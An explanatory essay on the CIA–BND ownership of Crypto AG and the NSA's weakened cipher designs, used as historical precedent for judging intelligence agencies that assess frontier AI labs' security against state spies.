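# Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG as precedents for intelligence agencies assessing AI lab security

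## What signals intelligence agencies do and what it means for them to vouch for security

A signals intelligence agency intercepts and decodes communications for a government. The United States has the National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain has GCHQ. Such agencies often protect their own government's communications too, and that work has led them to advise others on which ciphers to use, which products to buy and how to keep intruders out. People take this advice seriously because few others know as much about how codes fail. At least twice, though, an intelligence agency has backed a product whose protection it could defeat. The CIA and Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and the NSA promoted Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator whose designer could predict its output. In 2026 the NSA is working with frontier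 AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to keep foreign spies out. Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG are the obvious precedents for deciding how far to believe an intelligence agency that says such a company is secure.

### Two missions in one agency

The NSA describes its intelligence mission as collecting foreign signals intelligence for policymakers and the armed forces. It does so under Executive Order 12333 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which sets the rules for collection inside the United States. The agency says its protective mission is to keep threats out of national security systems, beginning with the companies that supply the military. Its staff build high-assurance cryptography and publish warnings about current attacks. The NSA also lists "combined defense/offence operations" with other parts of government among its protective functions,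 so the two missions are not fully separate.

For a long time, the missions of breaking codes and protecting them rarely conflicted. *Nobody But Us*, Buchanan's 2017 essay on the NSA's methods, illustrates this with two rotor machines from the Second World War, the German Enigma and the American SIGABA. Each side used its own equipment, so the Allies could attack Enigma as hard as they could without weakening the security of their own messages. They guarded SIGABA so closely that troops had orders to destroy the machines before an enemy could capture one.

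That separation has mostly gone. A hostile army may run Windows, and so does a large part of the US government. Suppose an NSA analyst finds a flaw in Windows that Microsoft does not know about. The agency can keep the flaw secret and use it to read the hostile army's files, but this leaves American computers open to anyone else who finds or buys the same flaw. If the agency tells Microsoft instead, Microsoft will repair every copy of Windows, including the hostile army's. This protects Americans and gives up much of the intelligence, though not all of it, because careless targets install updates late. The Obama White House announced a general rule of exploiting flaws in the software that targets use and reporting flaws in American software. As Buchanan notes, these categories overlap, and the rule does not settle what to do about software that belongs to both.

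The conflict also affects staffing. A 1987 law made the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian body in the Commerce Department, responsible for the cryptographic standards of non-military agencies, and told it to draw on the NSA for technical advice. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) describes the joint working group the two agencies set up, with three members from each. The NSA's point of contact was supposed to be its deputy director for information security, but the NSA had filled that post with someone from the interception side. The technical director of the protective branch did not become co-chair until 1997. The public knew almost nothing of the group's internal fights, so a company that adopted a NIST standard in those years could not have told which of the NSA's missions had shaped the advice behind it.

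### Keys, keystreams and random numbers

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the secret key can unscramble it. Cryptographers want the method to be public, so that other experts can look for mistakes, and only the key to be secret. They consider a system strong if an attacker can do no better than try every possible key. A key of 128 binary digits has 2^128 possible values, roughly 3.4 × 10^38, which is too many for any computer to try.

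Many ciphers use the key to produce a keystream, a sequence as long as the message, and combine the two symbol by symbol. Number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25. If m is a letter of the message and k the matching number in the keystream, the encrypted letter is

c = (m + k) mod 26,

where "mod 26" means starting again at 0 after 25. The letter C (2) with a keystream value of 5 becomes H (7). The receiver's machine, set to the same key, produces the same 5 and subtracts it. An eavesdropper who can predict the keystream can do the same subtraction without ever learning the key. If the keystream is truly random and the sender never uses it twice, nobody can break the cipher, but those conditions are hard to keep. Kostyuk and Landau recall that Soviet code clerks reused such material during the Second World War, and American codebreakers were reading the messages a decade later.

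Physical processes such as electrical noise can supply truly random keys, but too slowly for modern communication. Software therefore uses a random number generator, a program that expands a short secret seed into a long sequence. (The technical term is "pseudorandom" generator, because the seed completely determines the sequence.) A good generator's output is unpredictable in the sense that no test a computer can run in reasonable time distinguishes it from true randomness.

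An attacker who can reconstruct the generator's internal state can work out the keys without breaking the cipher. If the keys are 128 bits long but the attacker can narrow the seed to 2^32 candidates, about four billion, an ordinary computer can try them all. The user would notice nothing odd, because messages would still encrypt and decrypt correctly and the keys would still pass statistical tests for randomness. The generator is therefore a very good place to weaken a product without leaving signs.

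A backdoor is a deliberate weakness that lets someone who knows of it get past a product's protection. Kostyuk and Landau compare it to a key under a doormat, although a well-made cryptographic backdoor, unlike that key, is useless to anyone who lacks the secret behind it. This possibility led to the doctrine of NOBUS ("nobody but us"), the belief that only the agency that knows of a weakness can exploit it. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director whom Buchanan quotes, gave the example of a flaw that takes "four acres" of supercomputers to exploit. In Hayden's view, the agency has no legal or ethical duty to repair such a flaw and may use it.

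If NOBUS held, it would remove the conflict between the missions, since the agency could read foreign messages through a weakness that endangered nobody at home. Judging whether it holds means forecasting what other people can do, now and later. Four acres of supercomputers are hard to copy, at least for a while, but someone else may find a programming mistake next week. A contributor to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, defends the idea in roughly this way, arguing that past failures prove only that particular attempts were flawed and that the real technical question is how long exclusive access can last. This seems right but incomplete, because the agency making the forecast gains from an optimistic answer, and the people who bear the risk usually do not know that a forecast has been made.

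### Five ways of vouching

Vouching for a product's security means giving others a reason to trust it. An intelligence agency can do this in at least five ways, openly or through someone else, and each requires the people relying on the assurance to accept something without proof.

An intelligence agency's endorsement can sell a security product. A buyer of cipher machines can open the casing, send test messages and hire a consultant, but cannot see who owns the seller or who influenced the design. This is why the secret ownership of Crypto AG mattered so much.

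A signals intelligence agency can write a cryptographic standard or help write one. A standard specifies an algorithm exactly so that products from different makers work together, and Kostyuk and Landau call an unstandardised algorithm a mathematical curiosity. NIST's standards formally bind only civilian federal agencies, but industry widely adopts them, in the US and abroad. The full text of a standard is public, but the reasons behind it may not be. A reader can see that a formula contains a certain constant without being able to learn how the author arrived at it or what else the author knows about it. Small changes to an algorithm can greatly alter its security, and only specialists who study it for a long time are likely to notice.

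Once NIST has set a standard, accredited laboratories test products against it under the US Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) validation scheme. A certificate confirms that a product follows the standard, but the customer has to assume that the standard itself is sound. If the standard is flawed, a product that follows it correctly will have the same flaw and still be certified by the government. Buchanan argues that the NSA used the credibility of this system, and doubts that companies would have trusted encryption backed by Russia or Iran as much.

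Recommending is looser, in that the agency advises people to adopt a product or practice. For example, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) warns American AI developers about Chinese firms copying their models' abilities and suggests countermeasures (CISA is the US civilian cybersecurity agency). Readers can judge whether the suggestions make sense, but they cannot inspect the classified evidence behind them or know what the agency left out, such as a flaw in a recommended product that it wants to keep for its own use.

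Last, an agency can certify an organisation. It examines a whole company, including its networks, buildings and staff, and formally states that the company meets some level of security. Investors, customers and other governments then rely on that statement. They can hardly repeat the examination themselves, and publishing the details would show attackers the company's weak points. So they depend on the agency's skill and its candour about what it found. The company also takes a risk, because it cannot check how the agency later uses what it learned.

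### Why AI labs need testers with a state's skills

An AI model's abilities reside in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. RAND, a US research organisation, calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) says that a large model's weights fill a file terabytes in size. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens, or about 750 words, with a finished model cost less than half a cent. Those models and prices are old, but the gap between training and running costs is what attracts a thief. Someone who copies the weights avoids the cost of training and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which the structure of the file may reveal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich,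 Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can also run the model without the developer's safeguards.

It is harder to say whether states are stealing weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records no confirmed public case as of December 2025. RAND had counted one leak of a leading model, arguably two, but the news stories it cited were about Meta and Mistral models that had got out onto the internet, not state break-ins. A competent spy service would keep a success secret, so the lack of public cases tells us little. There is better evidence that states want the labs' technology. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of distillation, which means sending a model millions of requests and training another model on the answers, and think it likely that the Chinese government was aware. Distillation produces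 only an imitation of the model that stolen weights would provide. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told a congressional committee that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology. In a statement published in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026), the NSA said that foreign services were "actively targeting" the labs' models, research and people. The NSA has an interest in making this claim, though the claim is not surprising.

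State attackers differ from criminal gangs mainly in scale. RAND's framework grades attacks by "operational capacity", from OC1, an attack by an amateur with a few days and $1,000, to OC5, the highest level.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 10 | several months | up to $1 million | criminal syndicates; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access |
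| OC4 | 100 | a year | up to $10 million | many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 | years | up to $1 billion | the most capable states, for their highest priorities |

RAND estimates that the leading states can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. Attackers at OC4 and OC5 have legal cover and can intercept communications infrastructure, and those at OC5 have expertise years ahead of anything public.

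Companies normally test their defences by paying someone to attack them, which security specialists call red-teaming. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no commercial service can fully simulate the best-resourced states (OC5). This is partly a matter of money, but in most countries a private firm that tapped a telephone network to test a client would also be committing a crime. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI labs, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge its market. But this conclusion is easier to believe because they are admitting a limit of their own trade. *AI Integrity* (2026) adds that ordinary red teams seldom understand attacks on machine learning, and that the specialists who do may lack the skills of a state's operators.

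Some proposals for securing AI labs therefore involve intelligence agencies. *AI Integrity* recommends that the US government run red teams against frontier companies and names the intelligence community as one possible host. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that companies may eventually need help from their own state's intelligence and security agencies to withstand another state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise think that some of the strongest protections may be out of reach without government assistance. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because one RAND researcher, Sella Nevo, is an author of both RAND reports and of *AI Security Priorities*. Still, the people who know best how a state would break into an AI lab mostly work, or used to work, for agencies that break into computer systems, and those agencies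 have sometimes vouched for security that they knew to be weak. How much should an agency's past conduct lower trust in its assessment of an AI lab?

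## Crypto AG: a cipher company secretly owned by the CIA and the BND

Crypto AG, based near Zug, sold cipher machines to governments, which used them for diplomatic, military and intelligence messages. In February 2020 American, German and Swiss journalists revealed that the CIA and West Germany's BND had bought the company in 1970 and had been selling most of its customers machines whose messages American and German codebreakers could read. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) tells the story from a leaked CIA history of the operation. American intelligence had already spent much of the two decades before the purchase paying the company's founder to limit what his customers could buy, so the purchase was less of a turning point than it sounds.

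### Hagelin's agreements with American intelligence

Boris Hagelin, the founder, was a Russian-born inventor who fled to Sweden after the Bolsheviks took power and to the United States in 1940. He brought a hand-cranked cipher machine with him, and the US Army adopted it as the M-209. A typewriter factory in Syracuse built about 140,000 of them. An enemy could break an M-209 message in a few hours, but by then an order about troop movements was usually no longer useful. After the war Hagelin went back to Sweden and later moved his company to Switzerland.

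In the early 1950s Hagelin's new machine, the CX-52, briefly defeated American codebreakers. They could already read very little Soviet, Chinese or North Korean traffic, and they feared that other countries would buy similar protection from him. They had some leverage, because he was loyal to the United States, wanted it as a customer, and knew it could ruin his market by selling surplus M-209s. He was also a close friend of William Friedman, the leading American cryptologist.

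Over dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1951, Hagelin agreed to sell his best cipher machines only to countries that the United States approved. Other countries would get older, weaker ones, and the Americans would pay him up to $700,000 in advance for the lost sales. Miller reports that the CIA and the NSA's predecessor argued about the terms for years, but that Hagelin kept his side of the deal from the start.

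Friedman's papers cover the next few years. The National Security Archive (2020), a private research centre in Washington that campaigns for declassification, has published them. In February 1955 Friedman took an officially authorised proposal to Zug, and Hagelin accepted it at once. The Archive treats this as the first known agreement to limit the strength of machines sold to particular customers. By 1957 the two men were discussing three grades of security. "West-oriented countries" would get the best, friendly neutrals such as Finland something weaker, and countries of "doubtful orientation" the weakest. Friedman put Indonesia, India, Egypt and the whole Near East in the lowest grade. Secret printed marks would identify the grade of each instruction booklet. Hagelin resented losing business to the German company Siemens under these rules and considered selling Crypto AG to it.

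In 1960 the CIA signed what it called a licensing agreement with Boris Hagelin, Crypto AG's founder. It paid him $855,000 to renew his commitment, plus a retainer of $70,000 a year. It also began giving the company $10,000 at a time for marketing, so that Crypto AG would win foreign government contracts instead of its rivals. The CIA was therefore helping to build the company's reputation a decade before it owned any shares. By 1967 the NSA was also designing the machines' internal workings.

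### The purchase of 1970 and the hidden owners

By the late 1960s Hagelin was nearly 80, and the arrangement depended on him personally. French intelligence offered in 1967 to buy the company together with the Germans. Hagelin refused and told the CIA. Early in 1969 Wilhelm Goeing, the head of West Germany's cipher service, asked the Americans whether they would join a new bid. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, agreed on condition that the French stayed out. The CIA and the BND paid about $5.75 million, half each, and Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* dates their joint ownership from 12 June 1970. (The museum is a Dutch one whose staff advised the journalists on technical matters.)

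The CIA left it mostly to the Germans to hide the transaction. Marxer and Goop, a law firm in Liechtenstein, held Crypto AG through a series of shell companies and bearer shares. A bearer share belongs to whoever holds the certificate, so no owner's name appears in the registration documents. According to the BND's account, the law firm earned its annual fee "less for the extensive work but more for their silence and acceptance". Swiss federal police investigated Crypto AG in 1994 and 1995 but gave up without establishing who owned it.

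The agencies appointed a new board, but only one member, Sture Nyberg, knew of the CIA's involvement. The chief executives also knew, though Miller says only that the last of them, Giuliano Otth, likely did. Hundreds of other employees sold or serviced the machines without knowing, and some came to suspect the truth. The agencies were not necessarily good at running an electronics manufacturer, so they brought in outside firms. Siemens gave business and technical advice in return for 5 percent of sales. The Americans later had Motorola repair unreliable products and told Motorola's chief executive that the work was for US intelligence. Nehring (2020) explains in *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* that Siemens also served as cover for the BND. An engineer or customer who noticed German influence could attribute it to the company's ordinary business with Siemens.

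Crypto AG was profitable for some years. Its sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million, or about $19 million, in 1975. Miller describes the profits only as "millions of dollars", which the two agencies divided each year and spent on other operations. The BND kept the accounts and handed over the CIA's share in cash in an underground car park. The company lost money in several years of the 1980s, and by the mid-1990s it would have failed without support from the US government. The CIA evidently thought the intelligence was worth a subsidy.

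### How the partnership ended

The Germans and Americans disagreed over which countries to deceive. American officials wanted to sell weakened machines to almost any buyer, and the targets included the NATO members Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, and after his release the Swiss press pursued his suspicions. German politicians feared the consequences if the BND's role became public.

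Sources date the German exit differently. Miller reports that on 9 September 1993 the CIA's station chief in Germany agreed to buy the BND's half for $17 million. GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, dates the withdrawal to the end of 1993 in its report *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). Crypto Museum lists the CIA as sole owner from 30 June 1994. Most likely, the agencies made the deal in 1993 and finished transferring the shares the following year. The BND soon lost access to the intelligence. One of its former officers, Jelto Burmeister, later wondered whether Germany was still among the few countries that the Americans did not read. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that it was not, since US agencies had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone.

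The CIA continued the operation alone for another quarter of a century, while the market moved from machines to software. Former Western intelligence officials told Miller that it also used money from Crypto AG to buy a second encryption company secretly and prop up a third. In 2018 the shareholders broke up Crypto AG and sold it, and the same Liechtenstein law firm handled the liquidation. Officials put the total price at $50 million to $70 million. Managers bought the Swiss part, which became CyOne Security and sells only to the Swiss government. Otth, who had run Crypto AG since 2001, became CyOne's chief executive. Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur, bought the brand and the foreign business and called his company Crypto International.

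Linde told Miller that he had known nothing of the CIA's role and had thought the old allegations were rumours. He was reassured that foreign governments still had contracts with Crypto AG, because he assumed they tested its products rigorously and would have left if they had found anything. But Linde had not seen any of their tests, and some of those customers may have been reassured by each other's contracts in the same way.

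### Who bought the machines, and what the agencies read

More than 120 countries used Crypto AG's equipment between the 1950s and the 2000s, although the leaked files name only about 62 customers. Saudi Arabia was the largest customer in 1981, followed by Iran, Italy, Indonesia, Iraq, Libya, Jordan and South Korea. India, Pakistan and the Vatican also bought from the company.

The published measures of the operation's success are shares of quite different things, and it is easy to confuse them.

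| Figure | What it is a share of | Period | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 40% | foreign governments' messages that the NSA decoded | at times, including the 1980s | CIA and BND histories |
| over half | intelligence from the NSA group that covered most of the world outside the Soviet Union and Asia | early 1980s | Miller's reporting |
| 80–90% | Iranian communications that US agencies could read | 1980s | CIA history |
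| about 85% | President Carter's questions about Iran's reactions that the NSA could answer | hostage crisis of 1979–81 | Bobby Ray Inman, then the NSA's director |

The 40 percent is a share of what the NSA managed to decode, not of the world's diplomatic traffic. During Iran's war with Iraq, US agencies intercepted over 19,000 Iranian messages from Crypto AG machines. Miller thinks the share they could read would probably have fallen below 10 percent if Iran had used other equipment. The NSA also read President Sadat's messages to Cairo during the Camp David talks of 1978. In 1989, the Vatican's traffic revealed that Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian dictator, was hiding in its embassy.

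The two leaked histories contain much less about what the agencies did with their knowledge of customers' crimes. They largely leave out the question, raised by Kornbluh (2020), of whether American officials who could watch human rights abuses unfold had a duty to expose or stop them.

The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they correctly suspected its Western connections. The operation gave the United States only indirect information about them, from what other governments wrote about their dealings with Moscow and Beijing. Miller's list of customers does include three Soviet allies, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Romania. The operation worked best against countries that could not build good cipher machines themselves and had to trust a supplier, and these did not include the main adversaries of the United States.

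Israel, Sweden, Switzerland and Britain also knew of the operation or received intelligence from it. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an article on the intelligence website Electrospaces, adds to this list the Maximator alliance, in which Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France worked together to break diplomatic codes. Its members exchanged the weakened algorithms in Crypto AG's machines. Through the alliance, France thus gained some of what the CIA had tried to deny it in 1970. The CIA's historians estimated that as many as five or six countries might have been reading the traffic. The access was therefore not strictly "nobody but us", though as far as anyone has shown, the additional readers were all friendly to the West.

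### Why customers trusted a Swiss company

A foreign ministry that could not judge a cipher for itself could still consider where the machine came from. During the Cold War, Indian and Egyptian officials had obvious reasons to distrust both American and Soviet equipment. Switzerland belonged to neither bloc, and it had no apparent use for Egypt's diplomatic messages and no ally to pass them to. The GPDel concluded that companies based in Switzerland benefit abroad from the country's neutral image, and that foreign intelligence services may want to hide behind such companies for that reason.

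Neutrality was a reasonable thing to look for, but it described the Swiss state, while the risk lay with the company's hidden owners.

Experts and the Swiss government disagree about whether the affair violated Swiss neutrality. Swissinfo, a Swiss international news service, quoted Oliver Diggelmann, a specialist in international law, who considers it a clear violation. Laurent Goetschel, a political scientist, thinks the question arises only if the Swiss authorities knew. The Bundesrat, Switzerland's federal cabinet, denies any breach of the Hague Convention of 1907. It says the article on equal treatment of warring parties does not apply because the case did not involve state restrictions or bans on their trade.

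### What Swiss intelligence knew

Part of the Swiss state did know, which matters a good deal on Goetschel's test. The GPDel opened its inquiry on 13 February 2020, questioned 32 current and former officials, and published its report that November. It found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company was exporting machines with breakable encryption. The service collected technical details and customer lists so that it could break the encryption too, and did not expose the company. After the service became a civilian office in 2001, American intelligence agreed to let it have the information it needed.

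This gave the Swiss useful intelligence, which they could also trade with other services. Swissinfo reports that GPDel member Philippe Bauer called it a service to the country, especially during a hostage affair in Libya. The knowledge also helped officials find and repair weaknesses in encryption equipment that Swiss institutions had bought. Because the Swiss and American services acted by mutual consent, the GPDel concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did. It considered the co-operation legal, but thought it wrong that the Swiss service had told no defence minister before 2019.

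Oversight failed almost completely. Until 2010, only the head of the foreign intelligence service and at most two colleagues knew where the service's access came from. They withheld this from their political superiors even while the federal police were trying to discover who owned the company. When the GPDel looked into cryptology in 2007, a fact sheet told its members that many manufacturers built weaknesses into equipment for some customers, and that American and allied agencies were behind the practice, but nobody mentioned Crypto AG. Bundesrat's *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), the government's reply to the inquiry, blames intelligence staff who wanted to keep the operation from political control, and denies that the minister lacked the means to supervise them. This explanation is convenient for the government, but it also means that the formal reporting rules did not stop a few determined officials.

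The GPDel believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities. It credits this partly to the authorities' ability to inspect and even influence the designs, which it says is possible only when the supplier develops and builds its equipment in Switzerland. It therefore regards buying federal encryption from abroad as irresponsible. But its own findings show that Swiss-made equipment still has to be inspected. Sometime between 2002 and 2008, officials learned that another Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure equipment to the federal government and two large companies. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* says that the Swiss broadcaster SRF later named the firm as Omnisec and found that its customers had included the bank UBS and the Swiss intelligence services.

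### Export licences and the successor firms

The companies that had bought the remains of Crypto AG faced most of the consequences. On 20 December 2019, before the story became public, the Swiss economics ministry withdrew the general export licences of Crypto International and another successor, TCG Legacy, though both could still apply to export individual shipments. In February 2020 officials filed a criminal complaint alleging that earlier export applications had given false information about the machines, and the police seized nearly 400 devices from the two firms. In June the government put off deciding on Crypto International's applications until prosecutors had finished.

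The GPDel objected to nearly all of this. It found no legal justification for suspending the licences, saw the criminal complaint as an attempt to hand a political problem to the courts, and said the indefinite delay had probably broken the state's duty to treat companies in good faith. The Bundesrat rejected the criticism, replying that nobody has a right to a general licence and that the ministry had serious doubts about the firms' internal export controls.

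By May 2021 the prosecutors had closed the case. They assumed that Crypto AG had exported machines with built-in weaknesses and that intelligence agencies had exploited them, but they found that since 2002 Swiss law had allowed the Swiss service to take part. The state restricted the business of a buyer who says he was deceived, but the prosecutors concluded that the officials who had known for 26 years had acted lawfully. The Bundesrat noted that hardly any foreign government had complained to Switzerland. Perhaps few were surprised, or they did not want to draw attention to the contents of their own messages.

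### How strong the evidence is

Most of what the public knows comes from two internal documents that reached the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF. SRF also had access to them. In 2004, the CIA's historical staff completed a 96-page account called *MINERVA*, after the agency's code name for the company. German intelligence officials compiled an oral history in 2008. The journalists read both in full, but their source let them publish only excerpts.

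There is little doubt that the documents are genuine. American and German officials did not dispute them when Miller asked. The GPDel obtained its own copy of the CIA history through Swiss intelligence and concluded from the service's additional information that it was genuine. It also found that passages about Switzerland were often imprecise and sometimes wrong, and suspected that the Americans who wrote it did not know the country well. Friedman's letters and reports, which the US government once reclassified and has since released again, independently support the documents' account of the 1950s.

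The figures for how much intelligence the operation produced are much less certain than the facts of ownership and weakened encryption. The Swiss inquiry confirmed those facts, and Swiss officials had used the weaknesses themselves. The figures come largely from people who ran the operation or worked for the agencies that did, and who were proud of it. Nobody outside those agencies has been able to check the 40 percent or the Iranian figure. Inman's recollection is consistent with the figures, but he ran the NSA at the time.

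The years after 1995 are also less well documented, because the CIA history stops there. The account of the CIA's departure in 2018 relies on current and former officials, most of them unnamed. Swiss intelligence broke the rules by destroying some of its correspondence with foreign partners between 2011 and 2014. The most complete Swiss account is a secret report of about 90 pages by Niklaus Oberholzer, a former federal judge, which contains the details that the GPDel left out of its public version. The GPDel offered to show the secret report only to the defence minister. The Bundesrat refused to accept this unless all its members could read the report, and it answered the inquiry without having seen it.

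## Crypto AG: how the machines were weakened and why the checks missed it

Crypto AG's customers tested their machines, and Italian, Egyptian, Argentine and Yugoslav experts all found weaknesses. Several of the company's own engineers did too, and one complained to the Swiss authorities as early as 1977. Yet sales continued for another four decades, partly because of what the NSA and its partners had changed inside the machines. Most of the public detail about these changes comes from Crypto Museum, which collects the machines and has worked from leaked CIA and BND papers.

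### Strong and weak versions of the CX-52

The CX-52, the mechanical machine that had defeated American codebreakers in the early 1950s, enciphers one letter at a time. The operator dials in a letter and pulls a lever. Six wheels, each with a ring of pins the operator set beforehand, determine how far the print head turns, and the machine prints the letter it lands on. How far it turns is the keystream value for that letter. The wheels then move, so the next letter gets a different value. An eavesdropper's chances of breaking the cipher depend heavily on how regularly the wheels move.

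The company could change this by fitting different bars and wheels. It had secret designations for the variants, which Crypto Museum's *Hagelin CX-52* lists.

| Designation | How the wheels move | Wheel sizes | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| CX-52a | irregularly, each by 0 to 5 places per letter | 29, 31, 37, 41, 43, 47 | strongest of the wheeled versions |
| CX-52b | all by the same number of places | 29, 31, 37, 41, 42, 47 | weaker |
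| CX-52c | as in the wartime M-209 | 25, 26, 46, 42, 38, 34 | weakest |
| CX-52/RT | no wheels; a paper tape supplies random values | none | unbreakable if used correctly |

A keystream can take a long time to repeat and still be predictable. The wheels of a CX-52c move one place per letter and all return to their starting positions together after 101,405,850 letters, the lowest common multiple of their sizes. No embassy would send that much on one setting. But the M-209, which an enemy could break within hours, had the same cycle.

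Customers could not tell which variant they had, because the designation did not appear on the machine. In a 2021 paper, Wessel points out that two machines labelled "Type CX-52, Series D" could work quite differently, and considers this a ruse to keep customers uninformed. Governments on the American blacklist could also buy the C-52, a simpler machine with regular stepping.

Selling by category was awkward because the NSA would not show Hagelin its list of targets. In 1960 he sold a large batch of tape machines to Brazil, then learned that Brazil was on the list and persuaded the Brazilians to swap them for a breakable model. Crypto Museum also reports that in 1957, with unsold stock piling up, he secretly sold 347 CX machines to countries that were not supposed to have them. Those secret sales do not fit well with Miller's statement that Hagelin kept his side of the deal from the start.

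A CX-52 was very hard to break if the operator chose good settings, but some settings made the keystream repeat after a short stretch. The Swiss National Museum's *The CX-52 cipher machine and an espionage scandal* (2020) describes how the NSA also produced "alternative" manuals that steered customers towards poor use. A cipher clerk could therefore follow the manual exactly and still choose weak settings. According to Crypto Museum, an early plan for such manuals came to nothing, and the NSA and CIA did not agree to rewrite the manuals until 1963. A manual that the French military police received with their machines that year gives more advice on proper use than other customers got.

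In 1965 Peter Jenks, a mathematician at the NSA, found a way for the agency to rely less on customers' mistakes. He modified the CX-52 so that it always produced a long cycle, but one that the NSA could predict. Crypto AG sold the CX-52M as a more secure model, and customers ordered many of them. A customer who checked the new model for the old fault, short cycles, would have found none.

### Logic that only looked random

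By then the company was moving to electronics. Its first electronic machine, the H-460, came out in 1970 with logic that Jenks had designed in the mid-1960s. It used shift registers instead of wheels. A shift register is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At each step the bits move along one cell, the bit at the end becomes the next bit of the keystream, and a new bit, calculated from some of the others, fills the empty cell.

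The following example is a simplification and does not describe any Crypto AG machine. Take a register with five cells and the rule

x(n+5) = x(n+2) + x(n) mod 2,

so that each new bit is the sum of the oldest bit and the third oldest, with 1 + 1 = 0. Starting from 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, the register produces

10000 10010 11001 11110 00110 11101 0

and then starts again. Five cells can hold 32 patterns. One of these, all zeros, would produce nothing but zeros, and the register passes through each of the other 31 before repeating. The output looks well mixed. It has sixteen 1s and fifteen 0s, and every pattern of five bits except 00000 occurs exactly once per cycle.

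An eavesdropper can break it with two letters of guessed text. Teleprinters of the period used five bits per letter, so anyone who guesses the first two letters of a message, perhaps from a standard greeting, can subtract them from the encrypted version and recover ten bits of keystream. Suppose these are 1000010010 and the eavesdropper knows that the register has five cells but not which ones the rule adds together. The rule must have the form

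x(n+5) = c₀x(n) + c₁x(n+1) + c₂x(n+2) + c₃x(n+3) + c₄x(n+4) mod 2,

where each c is 0 or 1. The sixth to tenth bits give five equations:

- 1 = c₀
- 0 = c₄
- 0 = c₃
- 1 = c₂
- 0 = c₁ + c₄

So c₀ and c₂ are 1 and the rest are 0, which is the original rule, and every later bit follows from it. Someone who already knew the rule would need only five bits. Making the register longer does not help much. A 100-cell register can produce about 1.3 × 10^30 bits before it repeats, but 200 consecutive bits are enough to reconstruct it.

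Real machines such as the H-460 combined several shift registers, and designers could add nonlinear steps that the simple algebra above cannot solve. The H-460's exact logic is not public, and Crypto Museum is still asking for circuit diagrams. According to Crypto Museum's *H-460*, Jenks arranged the registers so that their output appeared random but was "more or less predictable" to the NSA. His backdoor reduced the work of breaking a message, but the agency still had to build special machines to do it, at considerable cost. The one known exception was the CSE-280, a voice encryptor that hid the key itself at the start of each transmission.

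The HC-500 series, introduced in 1977, encrypted messages in software on a Motorola processor. Crypto Museum's *Hagelin HC-570* explains that the NSA wrote the algorithm in two versions. NATO countries, Switzerland and Sweden were supposed to get the secure version, and almost everyone else got the breakable one. A government could therefore correctly find its own machine secure but learn nothing about the same model in another country's embassy.

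Designing the logic appears to have helped the NSA read far more traffic. According to Crypto Museum's figures for 1980, the agency could read about half the CX-52 traffic it intercepted, but 96 percent of the traffic from Crypto AG's electronic machines. For new machines from Gretag, an independent Swiss rival, the share was around 7 percent.

### Engineers who repaired too much

The agencies first had to fool Crypto AG's own engineers, who worked on the algorithms every day. Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, repaired machines that the agencies wanted weak. In 1974 he strengthened the MCC-314, which encrypted large volumes of traffic, after Austria and Yugoslavia found its flaw. He then replaced the rigged algorithm in the Syrian army's CSE-280s, and the NSA could no longer read Syrian traffic. Heinz Wagner, the chief executive, fired him in March 1977. The CIA and NSA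 had opposed the firing because they thought an aggrieved former employee could seriously endanger the secret.

Frutiger gave a Swiss newspaper a different account in February 2020, saying he had known about the operation, had actively co-operated with the CIA and NSA, and had resigned for reasons of conscience. Crypto Museum takes the minutes of a 1975 meeting with NSA staff as evidence that he knew. But a willing partner would probably not have repaired Syria's machines, so he may have known about the operation and resisted it.

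Jürg Spörndli, an engineer who did not know the machines had been weakened, caused more trouble. In the autumn of 1978 Egypt complained about the T-450, a teleprinter encryptor with logic similar to the H-460's. Spörndli wrote a fix that made it impenetrable. Dave Frasier, a cryptologist at the NSA, wrote another that the agency could still break with more computing power. According to Crypto Museum's *T-450*, Crypto AG's research chief took Frasier's version to Cairo and presented it as his own invention. A few months later Spörndli showed that 100 characters of known text were enough to break the HC-500 series. Jenks had meant that algorithm to last at least 20 years, but it had been on the market for less than two, and the company had sold more than 1,700 of the machines.

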